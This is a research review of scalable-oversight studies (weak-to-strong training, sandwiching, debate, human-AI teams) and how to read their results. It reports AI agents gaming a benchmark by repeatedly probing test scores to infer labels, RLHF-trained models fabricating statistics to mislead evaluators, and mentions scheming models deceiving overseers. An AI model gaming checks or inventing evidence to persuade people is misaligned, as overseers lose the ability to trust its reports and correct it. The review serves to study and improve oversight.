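A large model can outperform the small model that supplied its labels. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because the large model may already be able to tell, for example, whether an answer to a science question is correct. The labels then only have to show which distinction the task requires, and labels that are right most of the time may be enough. But the large model can also learn to predict the small model's mistakes, in which case it ends up no better than the small model.

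The results varied by task. On standard language tasks, the PGR was above 20% even for very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest models. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, it was usually about 10%. This last result is the most worrying because developers train chatbots on such predictions.

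Burns and colleagues improved the language results by rewarding the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels. With weight α on the model's own prediction, rounded to yes or no, the training target is

(1 − α) × weak label + α × own prediction.

For example, if the small model gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the large model leans towards "yes" and α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1, or about 83%. With the smallest supervisor and the largest model, this method raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It works only if the large model's own answers are usually better than the small model's labels. Researchers can check that here, but they could not on a task that nobody can do.

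### The supervisor's mistakes

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different results. Burns and colleagues compared labels with random errors to labels with errors the large model could easily predict. Random errors did little harm, because the large model couldn't learn them and picked up the correct pattern instead. When the errors were predictable, it copied them and hardly improved on its supervisor. This supports Bowman's doubt about the chess proposal, since an assistant that makes random mistakes is probably too easy a test.

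In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the small model's answer to the text of every question, so that the large model could match the labels just by repeating it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence method. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say. If so, replacing human supervisors with small models may make the results look too good, because small models' mistakes seem to be hard for large models to imitate.

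*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that a strong model gains less from a weak model's labels when the two make similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in the models' accuracy. Part of the gain came from the weaker model knowing things that the stronger one didn't. Human supervisors might have an advantage, since people probably know different things from models, but human mistakes might also be easier to imitate. Experiments with two models can't show which effect would be larger. Burns and colleagues suggested checking their results by having children of about eight supervise the strongest models.

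### Later methods and the starting point

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried to remove the weak model's mistakes before training. They trained a small network to predict from the weak model's internal activity whether each label was correct, and kept only the labels the network rated highest. On general-knowledge questions, models trained on the filtered labels did not differ significantly from models trained on correct answers in five of eight cases, and did significantly better in one.

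The network needs correct answers to learn from. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU questions and then used it on other multiple-choice tests. This is reasonable if experts can answer related questions, but it would be harder to justify in a field where nobody can. The network also became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

Their results also show that a high PGR can be misleading. In one case, the weak model scored 43.1% and the strong model scored 73.8% before training. Training on a random selection of weak labels raised the strong model's score to 74.7%, compared with 81.2% for correct labels. Burns and colleagues' formula gives a PGR of (74.7 − 43.1) / (81.2 − 43.1), or 83%, but the untrained strong model would already have a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement from the untrained strong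 model, which gives 12%.

Sandwiching avoids this problem by requiring the team to beat both the unaided non-experts and the model alone (T > M). This difference matters in practice, because in some of Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, a large model trained on weak labels did worse than the same model with no extra training.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better training methods. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

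The agents could have their predictions scored as often as they liked, so the test questions effectively became part of development. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which label was correct. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers caught and disqualified such cheating. The best method still reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, so it had not just exploited the chat questions. But when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise.

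### A website the user cannot design

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* returns to the problem of conveying a person's goal to a model, in this case for a website. The researchers scored the requirements document that the model wrote for the user, which is easier to assess than a whole website.

The user starts with a short request, such as a site for sharing recipes. The model turns it into a tree of topics, with broad headings that branch into small decisions. It works through the branches one at a time, asking the user to choose between options or rank them. For example, it listed possible aims for a university website, and the user picked easy-to-find information, convenient access to internal systems and the university's image. After each topic, the model summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. It writes the document when no topics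 remain.

The ground truth is the user's intention, in the form of a list of requirements, so

alignment score = requirements satisfied by the document / all requirements on the list.

One published example, for a tool that monitors website speed, lists nine requirements for the user interface. The document fully met four, partly met three and missed two (access for other programs and a command-line tool). Partial matches count as half, so the section scores 5.5 / 9, or 0.61.

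When the user's intention is the standard, an expert can judge whether the document provides for a command-line tool, but can't overrule the user about whether the site should have one. The score also ignores anything the user didn't ask for, so a document that included every feature a website might have would score well, although the user might not want to pay for the result.

The researchers tested 37 cases with each of three models. They compared the tree with an ordinary conversation and with a coding tool that worked from the first request and asked no questions.

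| Model | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |

The tree scored highest with all three models. Its largest relative gain was with Gemini, where it scored 54% higher than ordinary conversation. However, ordinary conversation scored lower there than asking nothing at all, and the tree's gain over the coding tool was 19%. The rise over conversation is also smaller, from 0.40 to 0.53, when the scores for the document's five sections are simply averaged. With Claude, the tree led the coding tool by only 0.021, which could easily be chance with 37 cases.

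The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, using only how often users replied that they didn't care about a topic. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the average score rose from 0.616 to 0.629. Adding rewards based on the hidden requirements raised it to 0.659, but this uses the expert's standard in training, which sandwiching is supposed to prevent.

### Models in both human roles

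The main results involve no human non-experts or experts. The researchers collected information about real websites, and language models turned it into the intended requirements and the scoring lists. DeepSeek-R1 played the users, and a Qwen model graded the documents. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable as users because they would not say that they didn't know or didn't care.

To check the grading, the researchers compared the judgments of three models, which agreed with each other on about 87% to 90% of them. This agreement doesn't guarantee that the judgments were correct, since models can share the same mistakes. Human annotators found only 0.5% of the listed requirements unreasonable. People also graded some of the finished websites and, like the automated grader, gave higher scores to those built from the tree's documents.

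The check on the simulated users is less reassuring. Human annotators who answered the same questions on a user's behalf agreed with each other 72.2% of the time. On the questions where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1, as the simulated user, matched their answer 67.7% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the second leaves out the questions on which people disagreed.

Other research gives reasons for caution about simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult customer-service tasks and understated it on hard ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators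 for Interactive Agents* (2026) adds that simulated users can reveal information too early. In the website experiment, early disclosure would probably help ordinary conversation more than the tree, since multiple-choice answers give the user less opportunity to volunteer information. Excessive cooperation might favour the tree, because a real person could get tired of answering so many questions.

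The only real user was a hired non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. The alignment score rose as this person answered more questions, as it had with simulated users, and the person said the system allowed detailed control. But the researchers had supplied this user's requirements too, so the experiment did not test whether the questions could help people work out what they wanted.

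## What a positive result shows

A sandwiching experiment can have three kinds of positive result. In the weakest, the team of non-expert and model beats the unaided non-expert (T > U). In a stronger one, the team also beats the model working alone (T > U and T > M). In the strongest, the team comes close to the experts (E), and the non-experts also know which of their answers are right.

The weakest positive result, a score above U, is easy to get. The design requires a model that does better than the non-experts, so a participant who copies all its answers will score M and beat U without checking anything. This result shows that the model is useful to people who do worse than it on the task, but not that they can supervise it.

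A positive result means more when non-experts can't succeed just by believing the model, as in a debate, where the advisers argue for both answers. Deference therefore can't explain why judges in the experiment by Carro and colleagues improved after reading a debate. However, when Carro and colleagues put statements from the same set to five commercial models before any debate, the models were right 85% to 93% of the time. The human judges, who finished at 57.6%, would have scored far higher by asking one of those models and accepting its answer.

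If the team also beats the model alone, the person must have done more than copy the model's answers and contributed something it lacked. This could be skill at supervision or a few answers the person happened to know.

Only the strongest result would let a developer do without experts. Accuracy near E isn't enough, because the developer also has to decide which verdicts to act on, with nobody to check them. Confidence has been a poor guide so far. Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that judges gave with at least 85% confidence. This discarded 72% of the verdicts and raised accuracy from 61.3% to only 75.0%.

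### The share of the gap closed

One number can express how far a team gets from the second claim towards the third:

share of gap closed = (T − larger of U and M) / (E − larger of U and M).

The share of the gap closed is 0% if the team only matches the stronger of its two members, 100% if it matches the experts, and negative if it does worse than the stronger member alone. Bowman and colleagues did not calculate this share, but it can be calculated from the individual scores they published in 2022.

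| Task | How they tested the model alone | Larger of U and M | Team (T) | Experts (E) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Simply asked | 59.2 | 76.8 | 93.5 | 51% |
| Stories | Best of 20 attempts | 66.9 | 76.8 | 93.5 | 37% |
| Exam questions | Simply asked | 57.2 | 75.4 | 90.0 | 55% |
| Exam questions | Five solved examples | 61.9 | 75.4 | 90.0 | 48% |
| Exam questions | Best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 75.4 | 90.0 | 40% |

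On the exam questions, the same team closed 40% or 55% of the gap, depending only on how well the model was prompted when it worked alone. The lower figure is probably the better estimate of what the participants added, because a developer could get the best-of-20 result without them, although it did need five correct answers. Researchers who put little effort into prompting the model alone will make their technique appear to close more of the gap.

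The share of the gap closed depends on the estimate of expert accuracy. If specialists could score 95% on the exam questions, the share would fall from 40% to 33%. It is also erratic when the gap is small. If the model scores 88% and experts score 90% on a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer closes half the gap.

### Winning without oversight

A team can beat both its members without anyone judging the model's work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, the person scores

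0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%.

Now the person gets access to a model that is right 60% of the time. They answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to everything else. The team scores

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%.

This is 12 points better than the model. If experts scored 90%, it would close 40% of the gap between the model and the experts, the same share as on the exam questions in 2022. But the person never examined any of the model's answers, and would have accepted any false answer on the other 70% of the questions.

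If k is the share of questions the person knows and M is the model's accuracy, the team's lead over the model is k × (1 − M). The lead shrinks as the model improves. With a 90% accurate model, the same person's team scores 93%, a lead of 3 points.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and on the ones they don't. That may overstate the team's score, since questions that people can answer are often easy for models as well. Suppose the 60% model is right on 90% of the questions the person knows and on about 47% of the others. The team then scores 63%, and the lead is 3 points instead of 12. If the person mostly knows the kinds of questions the model tends to get wrong, such as arithmetic, the lead will be larger than 12 points. The calculation also assumes that people can tell which answers they know.

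The rule closely fits the 2022 exam results. An unaided score of 57.2% on four-option questions implies that participants knew about 43% of the answers. If they had accepted the simply prompted model's answer to the rest, they would have scored 75.6%. They actually scored 75.4%. On the stories, the same calculation gives 72.0%, almost five points below the actual 76.8%. The match on the exam could be a coincidence, and using the model's best results instead raises the predictions to 80% for the exam and 77% for the stories. But the scores alone give no reason to think that participants did more than answer what they knew and defer to the model on the rest.

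### The 2022 conversations again

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the conversations, which Bowman gave them along with data from an unpublished replication using a stronger model.

Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong (p = 0.013). Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and participants who reset the chat at least once were also less likely to be right. They did best on questions where they sent the model no messages. The pattern was stronger in the replication, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages. On the stories, neither dataset showed this relationship. Recchia and colleagues point out that participants' own knowledge would hardly have helped them there, because nobody had time to read the whole story.

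People ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, so lower scores after more messages don't mean that questioning the model did harm. The high score without any messages is good evidence that participants already knew some answers. The evidence that they deferred to the model on the others is weaker, since an average of five messages is a lot for someone who intends to accept whatever the model says. Still, the exam conversations provide little support for Bowman and colleagues' suggestion that cross-examination contributed to the results.

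### Four hard questions and a chat

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people would know few of the answers. They recruited 192 participants online and gave each four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when asked directly, so M was 75%.

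Participants first gave a probability for each option. They then talked to the model without using the internet and gave a new probability, spending a median of about seven minutes per question. Their instructions included the methods that had seemed to work in 2022. Before the conversation, half of the participants also saw two arguments written by the model, one for each option.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% with the model's help, so the weakest claim, that the model helps non-experts, held. But the team did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.007), so the stronger claim, that the team outperforms the model, did not hold. Participants would have scored four percentage points higher by accepting every direct answer from the model.

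Recchia and colleagues preregistered eight predictions, and four failed. One was that the team would beat the model. The other three were that seeing the paired arguments would increase participants' gains in accuracy, raise the probability they gave to the right answer, and help them tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. None of these three effects was significant. Participants who saw the arguments scored 73%, and the others scored 69%.

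The published counts also show how participants did on the questions the model had got wrong. Participants got 72 of these 192 questions (one per participant) right, or 38%. Their overall accuracy implies that they scored about 82% on the 576 questions the model had got right. After the conversations, then, participants were right on 72 questions that the model had got wrong, and wrong on about 100 that it had got right.

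Participants got 40 of the 72 right through skill, either by noticing that the model had contradicted itself or by piecing the answer together from several replies. Those 40 make up 21% of the model's mistakes. In another 20 cases, the model gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, participants had clicked the wrong option by mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules or learned nothing useful.

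A simple condition determines whether such a team can win. Let a be the share of the model's right answers that the team keeps, and r the share of its wrong answers that the team corrects. Then T = aM + r(1 − M), and T exceeds M only if

r / (1 − a) > M / (1 − M).

A team can beat a model that is right 75% of the time only if it corrects wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Participants corrected 38% of the wrong answers and spoiled 18% of the right ones, a ratio of about two. They had some ability to tell good answers from bad, but not enough to improve on a model that was usually right. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed nine.

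In an unplanned analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who saw both arguments did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). This is the experiment's most encouraging result, and it is worth testing again with more than one such question per person.

### Twenty minutes of research

These participants had little time and nothing to check the model against. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers and paid each of them $17.50 per question for 48 questions on similar subjects, spread over several weeks. GPT-4 supplied an answer and its reasoning for each question, and 36 of the 48 answers were right. Participants knew only that most of the answers were right. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without AI tools.

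Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one case, they had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about being able to do nothing but cry at a funeral. The two options differed in one word, and the first item on the list was to look up that word.

All three registered predictions failed. Recchia and colleagues had expected the list to lead to more correct answers, a higher final probability on the correct answer, and a larger improvement in that probability. Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, both below GPT-4's 75%, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse on all three. In the second wave of 39, who also earned $15 for each correct answer, there was no difference.

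Participants recorded their confidence before they saw GPT-4's answer, after they saw it, and after their research. They moved further towards its right answers than towards its wrong ones. But in both groups, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many took finding no evidence against the answer as confirmation. One participant, who had followed up all the research questions on a medical case, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

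Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, because it makes sense to trust a usually reliable adviser's answer a little more when a search finds nothing against it. But the search is only useful if it would have found something when the answer was wrong, and for non-experts it often didn't. When specialists reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's twelve wrong answers, they judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

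Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Recchia and colleagues hadn't assigned them at random, and with so few people the true average could easily be several points higher or lower. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, better than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

This group shows how much the weakest claim depends on what the unaided people are allowed to use. Participants improved a great deal on their own first impressions after seeing GPT-4's answer and doing research, but they may have done no better than unaided people with the same time and internet access.

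In the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit these conclusions to the simple techniques they tried. They did not test longer debates, for example, and better research questions might have helped.

### Human-AI teams in general

Human-AI teams that beat the person alone but not the AI alone are common in other fields. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

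The teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of the person and the model working alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain over people alone "human augmentation" and reserve "synergy" for teams that beat both members.

When people were better than the AI, the team tended to beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the team tended to do worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the team scored 69%. People alone scored 81% at identifying birds, and the team scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI.

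Sandwiching requires U < M, and in experiments of that kind teams usually do worse than the model alone. A positive result is more interesting because it is unusual, but that is also a reason to check how the researchers measured M.

The average covers doctors, students and crowd workers on very different tasks, and most of the AI systems were not language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work, but the experiments barely overlapped with the earlier set and led to the same conclusion.

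Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included a score for the AI alone. The other 91% can support at most the weakest claim, however large the improvement was.

Feedback may also affect the result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 figures. Synergy was somewhat higher in studies where participants were told how they had done, though the evidence was tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with positive synergy when participants also got feedback, and with negative synergy when they didn't. Participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment got this feedback after every question.

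### Comparisons that would make a result convincing

The simplest improvement is to give the unaided group everything the assisted group has except the model, including the same time and reference material, and to prompt the model alone as well as possible. The assisted group then has to beat some strategies that involve no oversight.

Always accepting the model's answer gives a score of M. Participants would usually score higher by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. To measure this second score rather than estimate it, researchers need to ask participants for an answer and a confidence level before showing them anything from the model, as Recchia and colleagues did. They can then keep each person's confident answers, replace the others with the model's, and score the result. This avoids assuming that the model is equally accurate on the questions people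 answer themselves and the ones they defer on. The confidence level below which people defer should be set using separate practice questions, because otherwise researchers could choose whichever level gives the score they want.

A fixed rule can also use the model's confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people and an AI system fact-checking AI output. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than relying on either alone. If such a rule is as accurate as a person and model working together, their conversation has added nothing to accuracy.

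Recchia and colleagues also recommend comparing techniques with open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to defend. They knew of no public test with a leading model as the adviser in which human judges did better using an oversight technique than with open consultancy. The debate experiments with human judges had used a version that is easier to beat, where the model is assigned an answer to defend.

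What people are shown of the model's work can also change how readily they accept it. In the same fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. An overall score can hide this difference, so researchers should report results separately for questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

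*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gives a useful measure, the rate at which people follow right advice divided by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong scores 1, whether they follow the model always or half the time.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that people can make the appropriate choice more often without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. The AI was right on 75% of trials, and the researchers varied how they presented its advice. In one version, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. In another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. In both versions, they were about 1.2 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice. The share of trials on which they made the appropriate choice still rose from about 62% to 67%, because they followed the AI more often. Following it every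 time would have raised that share to 75%.

Scoring the model's right and wrong answers separately requires enough wrong answers. If a model is right on 90 of 100 questions, researchers have only ten from which to estimate the correction rate, and the margin of error can be as large as about 30 percentage points. They can add more questions that the model gets wrong, but participants may become more suspicious than they would be in practice. A larger test with the natural proportion of mistakes avoids this but costs more.

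To support the strongest claim, researchers also need to report how many questions participants were sure about and how often they were right on those questions. Both figures should come from participants who got no feedback during the test. Researchers should also separately count the wrong answers that participants accepted with confidence.

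## What a negative result shows

A sandwiching experiment gives a negative result when the team does no better than its baseline. The technique may be at fault, but several other problems can produce the same result.

| Possible explanation | Control that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| The technique does not work | Run it again under better conditions and see it succeed |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Train a copy on the ground truth, and check that the model's input contains what it needs |
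| The model cannot yet play its part, for example as a debater | Put skilled people in its place, or have experts grade its arguments |
| Participants were untrained or unmotivated | Give them practice on other questions, pay for correct answers and mix in easy questions that show who is paying attention |
| There was no headroom | Measure the simplest baseline and the best achievable score on the same questions |
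| The sample was too small | Work out the necessary number of judgments beforehand, and report a margin of error |

No experiment can prove that a technique never works. Researchers can only make that conclusion more plausible by ruling out the alternatives.

A negative result can reflect a model's lack of knowledge or its lack of skill, and the two are easy to confuse. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra warned that the models of 2021 might be too weak to help evaluators or take part in debates. In 2023, GPT-4's debates did no better than consultancy, even though it had access to the whole story. Human debaters succeeded on the same kind of question, which suggests that GPT-4 lacked skill rather than knowledge.

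Participants' training and motivation are also separate problems. Recchia and colleagues tested motivation in their experiment with the chat assistant by varying whether pay depended on the quality of the answers. But payment can't help people who have no way of checking an answer. Practice might at least help them judge how confident to be, and Bowman and colleagues expected that training participants to do this would have improved their results. The judges in the human debates of 2023 also varied widely in accuracy. Michael and colleagues report that the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates between them, and that each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. An experiment that happened to recruit only from the other half would have made debate look much worse.

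### How many judgments are enough

The following is an original calculation, not one from the studies. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time without a technique, and researchers want to detect an improvement to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing the improvement if it is real. For two separate groups, the standard formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.20] / 0.05² ≈ 1,090,

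where n is the number of judgments in each group, so the experiment needs about 2,180 in total. A 10-point improvement would take only about 250 per group. If the baseline is a fixed number, such as the model's known score on the same questions, about 560 judgments are enough to detect the 5-point gain.

These figures assume that every judgment is independent, which is rarely true when each person makes many of them. If each person makes m judgments, and ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different questions, researchers must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 judgments per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each group needs about 2,130 judgments from 107 people. Having the same people work under both conditions avoids much of this increase.

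Few of the experiments with human judges were this large. Michael and colleagues collected 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4, so the difference between them has a margin of error of about 12 points. Their result therefore hardly excludes the ten-point advantage that debate had with human debaters. Carro and colleagues also measured whether the benefit of a debate carried over to related subtopics. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as a transfer. But the p-value was 1.0, so the experiment could not distinguish an eight-point gain, which would matter in practice, from no gain.

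Recchia and colleagues planned their sample size in advance. With 192 participants answering four questions each, they had an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations from the model's score. That is about four percentage points if a participant's four answers are independent. A small sample is therefore a less likely explanation for their failure to find an advantage.

### Short debates under a time limit

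The two reading experiments that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022 included several of these controls, so we can say more about why debate failed in them.

In the single-turn version, Parrish and colleagues had 14 experienced writers argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and choose up to three extracts as evidence. Crowd workers had 90 seconds with each story. About half of the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers. Workers answered 68.0% of these questions correctly with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts as well, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments.

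The sample was probably large enough to detect a five-point benefit from the arguments. The published data cover 1,472 questions, each judged by three workers, or roughly 4,400 judgments per condition if every question appeared in all three conditions. Workers also rotated through the conditions, so differences between workers should largely cancel out.

Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation. Workers earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer. About one task in ten was an easy question that anyone paying attention should get right, and the median accuracy on these was 88.9%. Only 6.2% of workers did badly enough on them to be barred from further tasks. In a pilot, varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made very little difference.

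Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Workers who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them, so the overall result probably doesn't hide a benefit from reading them.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they didn't respond to each other, so the researchers had writers add counter-arguments in the two-turn version. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot. Raters who had read the stories gave the arguments and counter-arguments average scores above 7 out of 10, and found that 90% of the counter-arguments for right answers and 85% of those for wrong answers replied to the opposing side.

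Judges could abstain, and lost money for wrong answers. When the rules made it worthwhile to answer with 60% confidence, the share of wrong answers was 17.5% without the arguments and counter-arguments and 20.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the rules favoured abstaining below 75% confidence, judges gave about 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, with or without arguments. Judges had plenty of room to improve, since unhurried readers answer more than 90% of such questions correctly.

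With most other explanations excluded, the technique itself probably failed, or at least a very short form of it did when judges could search the story themselves. The payment scheme may have contributed. In the single-turn version, writers earned 50 cents for each judge they persuaded to choose a wrong answer and 10 cents for each they persuaded to choose a right one. Parrish and colleagues chose these rates because arguing for a wrong answer is harder, but the rates also gave writers a strong incentive to make wrong answers convincing.

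Debate did better in later experiments, perhaps because the judges could not search the story. Letting judges question the debaters probably mattered less, since it made no difference in the GPT-4 Turbo debates.

However, the later experiments also compared debate with a weaker alternative. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen extracts for both answers. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single consultant, who had no reason to quote evidence for the other side. Their debates may have succeeded mainly because the judge saw quotations for both answers. If so, the two results are compatible, and it is still unclear how much the arguments themselves help.

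### A model that had not read the story

Wen and colleagues found that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing. This is a negative result for ordinary training from human feedback, not for a special oversight technique. The hurried evaluators judged the results but supplied none of the training signal.

Wen and colleagues controlled well for problems with the participants. They recruited 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with programming experience for the code, and paid them more for correct judgments. After the model was trained, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on the questions with one reward model, from 40.8% to 48.2% with the other, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on the programs. A few gullible people could not have caused this, because between 71% and 90% of evaluators did worse in each version. Nor did the evaluators try less hard.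 They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

Evaluators' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which was easy to spot. After training, it argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. In one case it made up statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing.

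The weak point was the model's knowledge. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o compared the versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. In most cases the model could therefore learn only to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

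They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement.

The correction also has limits. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and used no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining mistakes would be unusually convincing. They looked at the programs less closely, but found that about a third of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. A tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read.

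Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors who have no time to check a long source. The second point is a reasonable description of weak supervision, but it doesn't explain why the model being supervised should lack the story too. The original paper mentioned neither the shortened texts nor the withheld story.

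The human judgments still show that people can become worse at spotting errors when training rewards a model for persuading someone. They are much weaker evidence that this happens when the model knows the answer, which is the case sandwiching studies. Training a copy of the model on correct answers would normally reveal whether it lacks that knowledge. Wen and colleagues did train on correctness, and correctness improved, but they treated this as a check on their training code. If correctness had levelled off at a low level, that would have been a reason to look at what the model could read.

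### Easier or harder than the real task

If a technique fails in a well-controlled experiment, whether it will also fail with stronger models depends on whether the experiment was easier or harder than the real task.

Sandwiching is in some ways clearly easier than the real oversight problem. As far as anyone knows, the models in these experiments were not scheming, meaning deliberately deceiving their overseers to pursue aims of their own. Researchers can use experts or stored answers to find out what went wrong and revise the technique, as Bowman and colleagues intended. The questions are also short and have definite answers. If people can't supervise an unreliable but cooperative model under these conditions, it is hard to see why they would do better with one that is trying to fool them.

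Debate and consultancy weaken this argument somewhat because they make a model argue for wrong answers. Bowman and colleagues saw this as an advantage because even a helpful model then gives the overseer a realistic challenge. But Michael and colleagues point out that training a model to be helpful and honest may make it bad at lying, so these experiments could still be too easy.

In other ways the experiment is harder than real oversight. The participants are often strangers with minutes of preparation, while a company supervising an important system could hire skilled people, train them for months and let them spend a week on one answer. They would also have better assistants. Failures caused by haste or a clumsy assistant may disappear under those conditions, so they are weak evidence that real oversight would fail.

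Skill may not help with every kind of failure. Liu and colleagues asked the judges in their detective-story debates how much experience they had judging and taking part in debates, and how familiar they were with mysteries. None of these was associated with higher accuracy. Judges who already knew the particular manipulation were just as likely to be swayed by it, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. But the judges described their own experience, and professional training for this specific job might still help.

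Better assistants also have a drawback, because the model under supervision will improve too. Michael and colleagues describe physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran in 2020, in which the dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could confidently identify the faulty step. A more capable debater could presumably build such arguments more easily. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lists these arguments among the problems that one would have to assume away in a safety argument based on debate. Michael and colleagues saw little sign of them in their own debates, where a quotation could often settle the dispute.

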